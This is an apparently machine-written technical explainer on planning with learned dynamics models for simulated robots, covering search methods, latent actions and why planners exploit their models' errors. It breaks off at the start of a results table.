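# Planning over latent actions to avoid exploiting a learned dynamics model

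## Planning with a learned model, and two meanings of "latent"

Planning with a learned model is a method of control, or choosing actions for a robot or a simulated body. A neural network first learns from recorded behaviour to predict the results of actions. A search procedure, called the planner, then tests many possible plans on the network rather than on the robot, and the robot carries out the plan with the best predicted result. Part of the appeal is that the same trained network can be used for any goal supplied later, for instance as a photograph of the desired end state.

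The method has a known weakness called model exploitation, in which the search can select a plan because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for it. One proposed remedy is to search over codes instead of actions. A second network learns to compress short stretches of recorded behaviour into these codes and to turn codes back into actions. If every code decodes to something like the recorded behaviour, the plans should stay where the model's predictions are reliable. Researchers call this "planning in latent space", but they also use that phrase for an older technique that compresses the robot's observations and not its actions.

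### The planning problem

*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints that has to cross sections of a maze. At each time step the robot is in some state $s_t$, for example the positions and speeds of its body and legs, and receives a raw action $a_t$, the command that the environment accepts. Here a raw action is eight numbers, one per joint. The recorded data are trajectories of alternating states and actions, and they need not come from attempts at the current goal.

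A dynamics model, or world model, is a learned function $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Training adjusts $f$ until $f(s_t, a_t)$ lies close, on average over the recordings, to the state that actually followed. The task comes in separately. It may be a reward, a number that rates each step (forward speed, say), or a goal cost, the distance between the state at the end of the plan and the desired state. With a goal cost, planning over a horizon of $H$ steps means solving

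$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \|\hat s_{H+1} - s_{\text{goal}}\|^2, \qquad \hat s_1 = s_1, \quad \hat s_{t+1} = f(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

The hats mark predictions. With rewards, the planner instead maximises the sum of predicted rewards along the way. Only the starting state comes from the real robot. The model computes each later state from its own previous prediction, so an early error affects every later prediction. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, argue that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

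The usual defence is replanning, also known as model-predictive control. The robot executes only the start of the plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. The number of steps executed before replanning varies widely. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) had the robot execute a single action each time. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) had it execute a whole plan of 25 environment steps before planning again. Replanning limits how long an error can build up, but it doesn't change which commands the planner considers.

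### How planners search

A twenty-step plan for the quadruped consists of 160 numbers, and no formula gives the best ones, because the model is a neural network. The simplest approach is random shooting, which generates many random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and takes the best. Nagabandi and colleagues used this method, and it is still used because it has few parts. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it because the dynamics model is its only learned part, so performance depends on the model's accuracy.

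Its drawback is that random sequences rarely produce meaningful behaviour, and this gets worse with more joints and longer horizons, as *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) points out. Suppose a useful step only required pushing each of the eight joints in the right direction. A random command would be useful about once in 256 tries, and four random commands in a row would all be useful about once in four billion.

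The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples in rounds instead. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over plans, with a mean and a spread for every number in the plan, and typically starts from mean zero and spread one. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidate plans from the Gaussian.
2. Run each candidate through the model and score the predicted outcome.
3. Keep the best few, known as the elites.
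4. Reset the Gaussian to the mean and spread of the elites.

After a fixed number of rounds, the mean of the Gaussian becomes the plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced random shooting with CEM, and CEM is still a common default. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) drew 1,000 candidates per round, kept the best 100 and ran ten rounds, so its model scored 10,000 twelve-step plans for every decision. Maes and colleagues draw 300 candidates per round, keep 30, and run ten rounds on most tasks and up to thirty on one.

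Hafner and colleagues also compared CEM with random shooting, and CEM did better on all six tasks. But random shooting chose from only 1,000 plans per decision, a tenth as many as CEM sampled, so CEM's advantage could come from refinement, from the extra samples, or from both.

CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows. Its Gaussian also treats every number in the plan as independent, so it cannot express that two of the quadruped's legs should move together. After enough rounds, CEM may converge on one particular coordinated movement, but the first batch is uncoordinated noise, and every later batch builds on the plans from that noise that the model scored well.

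Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is closely related to CEM, but it averages all the candidates rather than keeping only the elites, with weights that decrease exponentially as the cost rises (*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, 2026).

Gradient-based planning doesn't need large batches. A neural network is differentiable, so the planner can compute how a small change to each number in the plan would affect the predicted goal cost. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The planner starts with a random plan, runs it through the model, computes the gradient of the cost with respect to the actions, moves the actions a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. This needs far fewer model evaluations than CEM, but it can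 get stuck. In a maze, for example, the route to the goal may first lead away from it, in which case every small change to the plan raises the predicted cost.

The experiments are consistent with this. Terver and colleagues found that gradient methods did very poorly on two-dimensional navigation and pushing tasks and were also weak on real-robot data. On a set of simulated arm-reaching tasks, where the robot can head straight for the goal, a gradient method beat every other planner they tried. CEM did best overall. Agrawal and colleagues have since got gradient planning to match or beat CEM on their tasks in about a tenth of the computing time, but only by retraining the model.

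### Variational autoencoders

Searching over codes requires a network that produces them, and the standard tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE). It has three parts. Take as its input a chunk $a$ of four consecutive raw actions for the quadruped, which makes 32 numbers. The encoder maps the chunk to a Gaussian over codes, $q(c \mid a)$, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each dimension of the code. The decoder maps a code $c$ drawn from that Gaussian back to a chunk $\hat a(c)$. The prior is a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on any input, usually the standard Gaussian $\mathcal N(0, I)$. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

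$$\mathbb E_{c \sim q(c \mid a)}\,\|\hat a(c) - a\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

The first, the reconstruction term, pushes the encoder to give different chunks clearly different codes with little spread, so that the decoder can distinguish them. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another) has the opposite effect. For each code dimension it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so it draws all the codes towards the same region around the origin and makes them overlap. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

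Without the KL term, the encoder can scatter the recorded chunks over isolated points. A code drawn from the prior will then usually land in the gaps between them, where the decoder has had no training and may output anything. If $\beta$ is too large, the code carries no information about the chunk, and the decoder can do no better than return the same average chunk every time. With tuning and some luck, an intermediate $\beta$ lets a random draw from the prior decode to a plausible movement.

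In control, the decoder usually receives the current state as well as the code, since the correct leg movement depends on the robot's pose. A code used this way to represent one or more raw actions is a latent action. Some papers call it a skill.

### Latent states and latent actions

The older technique applies the same machinery to observations. In 2018 Hafner and colleagues introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Its model compresses the images into a latent state, a compact learned description, and predicts forward from one latent state to the next without generating any images, so scoring thousands of plans takes little compute. PlaNet's training objective has the two terms of a VAE, but the reconstruction term concerns images, and the KL term compares the encoder's estimate of the current latent state with the dynamics model's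 prediction of it. The objective therefore measures how probable the images are given the actions, not how probable the actions are. The planner uses ordinary CEM over raw actions.

Recent joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) world models share this arrangement. An encoder maps an image $o_t$ to a latent state $z_t$, and a predictor learns to output $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. JEPA world models, as Terver and colleagues use the term, train the dynamics model on this prediction, without image reconstruction or reward. The goal is another image, and the cost is the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal image.

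Without a safeguard, the encoder in such training can collapse, mapping every image to the same point and making prediction trivial. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a frozen encoder from a pretrained image model. LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) trains the encoder together with the predictor and adds a term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. This term doesn't constrain the actions. In both systems, according to *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), CEM samples action sequences from a separate Gaussian and the predictor rolls out each one.

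Put a camera on the quadruped and the difference is easy to see. In a latent-state planner, the encoder reduces the picture to a short list of numbers $z_t$, and the planner then draws eight unrelated random commands for every step. The result is "a twitch, not a gait", in the words of Couso Coddou and colleagues. The predictor still returns a next latent state, and nothing obliges that state to look unusual, even if the real robot would have fallen over. In a latent-action planner, the planner draws a code $c$ from the prior, and the decoder turns $c$ and the current state into a short run of commands for all eight joints that resembles what the recordings contain for that pose. The two techniques combine freely, and a planner that searches over latent actions may well use a latent state too. They do different jobs, however:

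| | What the model predicts | What the planner samples |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel | next latent state | raw actions |
| Latent-action planning | next state, latent or not | codes, which a decoder turns into raw actions |

Compressing the state does not keep actions near the data, because the planner can still choose the action freely. Training fits the predictor to recorded state-action pairs, but the planner may pair a familiar state with an action that was never recorded in that state. Agrawal and colleagues make this point about gradient-based planning, and their experiments use DINO-WM, which already provides a good latent state.

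A theoretical result also suggests this. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regret of a plan, meaning how much worse its chance of reaching the goal is than that of the best plan. In environments without randomness, and under a further assumption about how goals are distributed, the bound is proportional to the number of steps times the square root of the model's training risk for the *worst* action. The bound therefore guarantees little for a model that predicts recorded gaits very well but twitches poorly, if the planner can propose twitches.

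PlaNet nonetheless worked well with raw actions. After 1,000 episodes it scored 951 on a walking task, against 968 for D4PG, a strong method without a dynamics model that had trained on 100,000 episodes. This is probably partly because PlaNet gathered its own data. It planned with the half-trained model, acted on the plans, and added the results to the training set. When a plan scored well because of a mistake in the model, acting on it recorded the data needed to correct that mistake. When Hafner and colleagues collected episodes with random actions instead, performance fell on all six tasks, and on three of them the agent needed the planned episodes to succeed. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn from a fixed set of recordings, so they can't correct their mistakes this way.

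### Latent actions from video without action labels

"Latent action" can also mean a code, inferred from video, for what changed between two frames. This use has little to do with keeping plans near the data. Most video has no record of the commands that caused the events it shows, so it can't be used to train an ordinary dynamics model. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) train two networks together on such video. An inverse dynamics model infers the code from a frame and its successor, and a forward model predicts the successor from the earlier frames and the code.

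The code could end up containing the whole next frame, so Garrido and colleagues limit how much information it can carry. One of their methods uses the KL term of a VAE. When they set its weight very high, the codes turned into noise and the forward model behaved as though it had no action input. Earlier systems such as LAPO, Genie and LAPA mostly restricted the code to a small set of discrete values. On varied internet video, Garrido and colleagues found that discrete codes captured too little. For example, they failed to reproduce a person walking into the scene, while continuous codes with limited information could reproduce this.

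The codes here serve as a common interface, because videos of people, cars and robots share no set of commands but can share a space of codes. Garrido and colleagues train a small controller that translates a given robot's known actions into codes. With this controller, a model trained only on natural video plans manipulation and navigation tasks nearly as well as models trained on labelled data from those domains. The controller maps raw actions to codes, whereas a decoder maps codes to raw actions, so a planner that proposes raw commands and passes them through the controller can still propose a twitch.

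## Why a planner finds its model's errors

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a clear example of model exploitation, which means choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. In its experiment, a simulated robot arm has to move a cube. In some failed episodes the gripper missed the cube, but LeWorldModel had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. With such a model, a sloppy grasp can score as well as a careful one, and a better search cannot fix that.

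Papers on the subject often describe the result as catastrophic. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (Ke, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses "catastrophic failure" for a plan that does well under the model and poorly in the real environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also warns of catastrophic failures from exploited model errors. The word refers to the drop from the predicted result to the real one, not necessarily to injury or damage. If the model predicts that a simulated quadruped will run fast and it falls over at once, that is a catastrophic failure in this sense.

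### Related problems with other causes

Every learned model makes prediction errors, but many of them don't affect planning. If the model understates the return of every plan by the same amount, the best plan still ranks first. If the model is badly wrong about a plan but still gives it a low score, the planner doesn't choose that plan. An error leads to exploitation only when it makes the planner rank a worse plan above a better one.

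Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build a formal definition on this point. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward it collects on average when the world behaves according to $T$. The real environment $T$ and a model $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

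They prove that such a pair almost always exists. With finitely many states and actions and a rich enough set of policies, the only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in exactly their true order or give them all the same value. However, the planner may never come across a reversed pair, and the difference between the two policies may be too small to matter.

A model's errors compound even along one fixed plan, without any search. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot touching something, after which the predicted and real trajectories can quickly diverge even if the model is accurate over a single step.

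Longer plans give the search more error to exploit, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues work out how much. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model places on the wrong next states. If the effective horizon (roughly the number of steps over which rewards count) is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, one policy cannot score more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another in the model and more than $\varepsilon$ lower in reality. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit is ten steps.

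A wrongly specified reward causes trouble even with a perfect model. Suppose the quadruped task rewards forward speed, and the robot gets it by diving onto its nose. The model may have predicted the dive correctly, and a planner with a more accurate model would choose it again. Researchers call this reward hacking. In model exploitation, by contrast, the robot doesn't get the reward that the model predicted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of exploitation can be restated as reward hacking with a suitable false reward, but that some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as exploitation. For example, if the true reward is for pressing one button and the false reward is for pressing another, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders however the world responds, so an error in the dynamics model couldn't have caused the disagreement.

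The model errors that a planner finds are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that someone has optimised to make a classifier fail. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws this parallel for planners that optimise actions against learned dynamics. A planner, however, searches for good outcomes and finds errors as a by-product. Its search may also go far from the data, whereas an adversarial example usually stays close to a real input.

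Some model errors lie close to recorded actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested small changes to recorded actions in two world models. The models predicted that some altered actions would reproduce the recorded outcome better than the recorded action would, but in the simulator the altered actions led to a different outcome.

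Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) called this phenomenon planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described policies that look good under a learned model but fail in the actual environment, usually because they visit states far from the training data.

### Selection favours overrated plans

A planner's search can find errors even when the model is right on average. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's error for each is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model has about a 1 in 740 chance of understating any particular plan's cost by more than 3, but roughly a three-in-four chance of doing so for at least one of the 1,000. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

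The average error of the chosen plan follows from a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The largest of $n$ such draws is on average about

$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

With 10 plans, the chosen plan's score is about 1.5 too high. With 1,000 plans, it is about 3.2 too high. PlaNet scores 10,000 plans for each decision, so its chosen plan's score would be 3.9 too high if the errors were independent.

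*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. The plans need not be equally good, nor the errors Gaussian, as long as the prediction for each plan is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, stated here for costs. The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan, and its true cost is no lower. Its prediction is therefore too low by at least as much as the best plan's prediction. Since the best plan's error averages zero, the chosen plan's predicted cost is, on average, no higher than its true cost.

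The effect is weaker when one plan is clearly better than the rest, because a typical error then doesn't change the choice. It is also weaker when the plans share their errors. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the chosen option is overestimated by half that amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero.

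*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a planner choosing among $N$ similar candidates, whose scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, overestimates its chosen candidate by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. The size of the errors therefore matters more than the number of candidates. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the overestimate, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds only about $0.6\sigma$.

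But $\sigma$ is not the same everywhere, and a planner that searches in rounds moves its candidates around. If the model understates the cost of one unusual movement, that movement joins the elites in CEM, and the next batch contains many variations of it. Gradient-based planning drifts in a similar way. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the model's optimism $\epsilon(a)$. The direction in which the planner changes the plan is then

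$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a).$$

The first term improves the real outcome and the second makes the prediction err more in the plan's favour, but the planner has access only to their sum.

Their experiment used one trained model of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and 300 saved states. In each state, they executed eight candidate action sequences from the recordings and eight from a long gradient search. For the recorded sequences, the real error at the end exceeded the predicted error by 1.9 on average, and the model's ranking of the eight had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ranking. For the gradient-search sequences, the real error exceeded the predicted error by 17.4 on average, and the correlation was −0.03. The sequence the model ranked first among these eight was actually the best in 12.0% of cases, about as often as a random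 choice would be.

However, using only recorded actions did not solve the task. The recorded sequence that the model ranked best ended further from the goal than the best-ranked sequence from the gradient search, with a real error of 30.1 against 24.3. The recorded sequences came from similar starting states but were unrelated to the current goal, so fewer of them were good options, even though the model could rank them more accurately.

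### How much a wrong prediction can cost

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a simple limit on the damage. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a candidate plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. The planner executes $\hat u$, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, while $u^\star$ is the candidate with the lowest true cost. Let $g$ be the largest gap $|\hat D(u) - D(u)|$ over all the candidates. Their Theorem 1 is

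$$D(\hat u) - D(u^\star) \le 2g.$$

The proof takes one line:

$$D(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat D(\hat u) + g \;\le\; \hat D(u^\star) + g \;\le\; D(u^\star) + 2g.$$

The first and last steps hold because no prediction is off by more than $g$. The middle step holds because $\hat u$ has the lowest predicted cost.

A planner might compare three plans for the quadruped. Plans A and B resemble the recorded gaits, while plan C is a violent jerk unlike anything in the data.

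| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The planner picks C, whose actual objective value is 8.0, when the lowest available is 1.0, so it loses 7. The largest gap is 7.5, so the bound is 15. Without C, the planner would have picked A and lost nothing, and the bound would have been 0.2, because the model's predictions for the other two plans are nearly correct.

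The theorem compares the chosen plan with the best *candidate*, so it doesn't cover cases in which the search never tried a good plan. Its bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the model adds 5 to the predicted costs of A and B, and C is not a candidate. The largest gap is now 5.1 and the bound is 10.2, but the planner still picks A.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, remove this slack. They first shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged, and then take twice the largest remaining gap. For A, B and C this gives 7, which is also the difference between the best and the worst plan. The bound therefore offers no protection here, which is appropriate because the model ranks the worst plan first.

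### Why a low average error is no guarantee

Developers usually judge a dynamics model by its average error on held-out recordings. You et al. give three lemmas that explain why this average doesn't limit the gap $g$.

Their first lemma relates the model's error in planning to its average error on the recordings. The average is still informative as long as the planner only considers situations within the support of the data. For example, if no situation comes up more than ten times as often in planning as in the recordings, the mean squared error in planning is at most ten times that on the recordings. No such bound exists once some candidate plans leave the support. A model can predict every recording perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about plan C, because no recording resembles it.

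The second lemma separates errors by sign. You et al. call a bad plan with a falsely low predicted cost a "hole". They bound the loss by the amount the model overstates the cost of the best plan, plus the depth of the deepest hole. In the example, this bound is 0.1 + 7.5 = 7.6, much closer to the real loss of 7 than the first bound. A falsely high cost on a bad plan does no harm, since the planner wouldn't have chosen that plan anyway.

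You et al. go further and write that only falsely low costs affect the loss, but their formula does not support this. Suppose plan A has a true cost of 1.0 but a predicted cost of 3.0, and plan B has a true and predicted cost of 2.0. A planner choosing between the two would pick B and incur a loss of 1. Falsely high costs matter less in a large batch, because a planner that passes over one good plan can choose another that is nearly as good, whereas a single plan whose predicted cost is far too low is enough to mislead it.

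The third lemma links holes to nonlinearity. If the predictor is linear everywhere, the predicted cost forms a single bowl with no false valleys, so You and colleagues conclude that a linear model has no holes. This conclusion is doubtful because, by the reasoning of the first lemma, a neural network that is linear on the data may not be linear away from it. Also, if the real system is nonlinear, the bowl can have its lowest point in the wrong place.

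The rest of their theory assumes a linear model, in which a matrix $\hat A$ multiplies the latent state at each step and the action adds a further linear term. They also assume that the one-step error is at most $\delta_0$ on the data and grows by at most $L$ per unit of distance from it. If no plan strays further than $r$ from the data, the loss over $H$ steps is at most

$$2\,G_H\,(\delta_0 + L r), \qquad G_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \|\hat A^i\|.$$

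Training lowers $\delta_0$, while $L r$ depends on where the planner goes. The bound multiplies both terms by $G_H$, which describes how much the model amplifies early errors.

In small artificial systems built to fit these assumptions, the planner lost nothing when its actions kept it near the data or when the real system was linear. When neither was true, it lost 0.61 in a mildly nonlinear system and 11.9 in a strongly nonlinear one. The corresponding bounds were 20.5 and 564, far too loose to predict the actual loss. Most world models in use are neural networks, for which the linear assumption fails and nobody can determine $L$ from the recordings.

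### Does prediction error track success?

You et al. also trained world models from camera images on two simulated tasks: TwoRoom, a navigation task, and PushT, in which a small pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. For each task, they trained models to predict either one step or several steps ahead, with three random seeds for each type, for a total of twelve models. They then planned with each model using CEM, with 300 candidates per round, 50 elites and a horizon of five steps. They measured validation error on held-out expert recordings.

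On PushT, the three one-step models had validation errors of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. A score that compared predicted and real trajectories in situations the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Within a single training run, the version with the lowest validation error succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the version from one epoch earlier.

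These results agree with the first lemma but are weak evidence for it. With only twelve models, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be measured as zero. The three one-step models on PushT also differed by at most about 16% in validation error, and with so little variation a correlation is hard to detect. You et al. call for repeating the experiment with five seeds, and report that choosing models by the new score worked no better than choosing them by success.

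The lemma shows that a low error on the data guarantees nothing about the error elsewhere. It doesn't imply that the two errors are uncorrelated, although You and colleagues draw that conclusion. The errors could still tend to fall together, for instance because more training reduces both.

A larger experiment suggests that reducing a model's prediction error does not reliably improve the planner's choices. Lu and colleagues took six released pairs of model and task and trained each further in three ways, for 18 cases in total. To isolate the effect of the model, they froze 128 of the planner's final candidates at each state, executed all of them in the simulator, and checked which one each model would have picked. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but on the first set of test states the choice improved significantly in only seven.

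Further training cut the error by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on a cube-moving task. On PushT, this closed half the gap between the candidate chosen using the model and the one chosen using the true outcomes. On the cube task, the choice did not improve, because training had mostly removed errors that the candidates shared.

Across all 18 cases, the fall in prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the improvement in the choice. For the fall in the part of the error that can reorder candidates, the correlation was 0.82. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) had already concluded that mean squared error was not a good indicator of planning performance. Lu and colleagues' results support the milder conclusion that it is useful but unreliable.

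### Comparing predictions with what happens

The most direct test for exploitation is to execute the chosen plan and compare the result with the prediction. The difference is the predicted return minus the received return or, if the planner minimizes cost, the real cost minus the predicted cost. A positive difference means that the plan performed worse than predicted.

Liu and colleagues tracked the real and predicted errors at the end of the plan during a gradient search at 720 states of the maze task. Almost all of the improvement in real error came in the first ten steps, when it fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the difference between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

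A model may overrate all plans alike, so an overestimated return does not prove that the planner exploited the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a gradient-based planner exploits its model more than random sampling does. Every planner overestimated its return by about 2, which was expected because the learned estimate of future reward was optimistic by design. At a horizon of ten steps, the planners' average overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19, so there was no sign that using gradients had made the overestimation worse.

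*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. It suggests that the differences are small because the planner uses a short prediction horizon and replans at every step.

A plan can also fail because the search missed a better one. Jia and colleagues separate this cause from bad predictions by using tasks with a known solution. They compare the model's predicted cost for that solution with its predicted costs for the candidates that CEM tried. If the known solution has the lowest predicted cost, the model ranked it correctly and the search missed it. On PushT with DINO-WM, missed solutions explained 17 of 20 failures on the development tasks and 29 of 34 on the official test episodes.

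In all 67 failures on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, CEM had tried at least one candidate that the model rated at least as good as the known solution, so poor search explained none of them. When Jia and colleagues executed the CEM candidates with the lowest predicted cost, 68 failed, and the real cost of all 68 exceeded the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3.

The cost function worked well on real outcomes, giving a successful plan a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time, but this fell to 54%, close to chance, when it was applied to the model's predictions. The model's errors also raised the predicted cost of good plans, which contributed to the failures. The known solutions had a real cost of 0 but a predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans CEM chose.

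The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues reduced only the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor, keeping the PushT tasks and the planner fixed. The model ranked a failing candidate above the known solution in 22% of CEM's failures at full precision and in 91% at 4 bits.

They also gave CEM four times as many candidates per round. On PushT, where the search had been the main problem, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. A second model, JEPA-WM, improved from 27 to 34 successes on Metaworld, though a difference of that size could be chance.

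## Latent action priors: searching over codes instead of actions

If a planner's worst choices are plans unlike anything in the recordings, one remedy is to stop it from proposing such plans. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) did this by using an autoencoder to compress actions into codes and having the planner search over those codes. Earlier work had used autoencoders to compress camera images for control.

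### The same search with different variables

A planner that searches over raw actions looks for the $T$ actions with the highest expected reward under the dynamics model. Mishra and colleagues cut the plan into $K$ segments $A_1, \dots, A_K$ of equal length and search for one code per segment:

$$
\begin{array}{ll}
\textit{Search over actions} & \textit{Search over codes}\\[6pt]
\displaystyle\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \qquad & \displaystyle\max_{c_1,\dots,c_K}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\\[10pt]
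s_t\sim P(s_t\mid s_{0:t-1},a_{1:t}) & s_t\sim P(s_t\mid s_{0:t-1},a_{1:t})\\[6pt]
 & A_k\sim P(A_k\mid A_{k-1},c_k)
\end{array}
$$

Both sides use the same reward $r$ and the same dynamics model, which generates the states $s_t$. The extra line on the right is the decoder, which produces every action, so the planner can no longer set torques to arbitrary values.

The decoder belongs to a variational autoencoder over action segments. Mishra and colleagues also give the decoder the previous segment of actions, so that consecutive segments fit together. Otherwise, one segment could end with a strong torque to the left and the next start with a strong torque to the right, even if both looked normal on their own. For the first segment of a plan, they set the previous actions to zero.

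This decoder doesn't receive the robot's state. That did no harm in the experiments, where the recorded torques were random and independent of the robot's pose, but it would matter for the quadruped, where the correct leg movement depends on the pose.

Mishra and colleagues called the whole autoencoder a latent action prior, although the prior of a variational autoencoder usually means only the fixed Gaussian over codes. The whole network acts as a prior because drawing codes from the Gaussian and decoding them gives a distribution over action sequences before anyone has specified a task. *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* (2024) later uses the term for a compressed action space, learned from demonstrations, that speeds up reinforcement learning for walking robots, with no planning involved.

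Mishra and colleagues searched for a plan with gradients, backpropagating through both the dynamics model and the decoder to adjust the codes. With the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.01, the search usually converged in about 100 iterations.

They expected two further benefits from searching over codes. First, the search has fewer variables. With two torques per time step, ten-step segments and eight numbers per code, a 60-step plan takes 120 numbers as raw actions and 48 as codes. Second, each code affects ten steps of movement, so changing a code should affect the reward more clearly than changing a single torque.

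The optimisation problem doesn't keep the codes probable under the Gaussian, so a long enough search could push them far from the origin, where the decoder has had no training. The short search probably helped prevent this. Adam typically moves each number in a code by no more than about the step size per iteration, so 100 iterations can shift it by roughly 1, which is one standard deviation of the Gaussian.

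### The two-joint arm

Mishra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm that moves in a plane. They chose it because random actions are enough to explore what it can do. They recorded 500 trajectories for the basic arm and 5,000 for each of two harder versions, one with a fixed obstacle and one with a cylinder that the arm can push. Each trajectory was 100 steps of smooth random torques.

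Their dynamics model predicts a segment of ten steps at once, whereas the models described so far predict one step at a time. Its inputs are the previous segment of states and actions and the planned actions. It is also a variational autoencoder, with a separate code for whatever the actions don't determine, such as the direction in which the cylinder bounces off a wall. The model samples this code from a standard Gaussian instead of having the planner choose it.

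They compared it with three other dynamics models. The first was an ordinary network that predicts the next state, and the second was the same kind of network trained on the errors of its own predictions over 20 steps. The third was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps, also trained over 20 steps.

The two planning tasks were moving the tip of the arm to a target and pushing the cylinder to a target. The reward was the negative distance to the target, minus a penalty for large torques. For each task and model, Mishra and colleagues drew 100 random targets, computed one plan for each and executed it without replanning. This is a demanding test of the predictions because the arm cannot correct errors along the way.

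The results below from *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* are costs (negative rewards), so lower is better. The gap is the real cost minus the predicted cost.

| Dynamics model | Search over | Reaching: real cost | Reaching: gap | Pushing: real cost | Pushing: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
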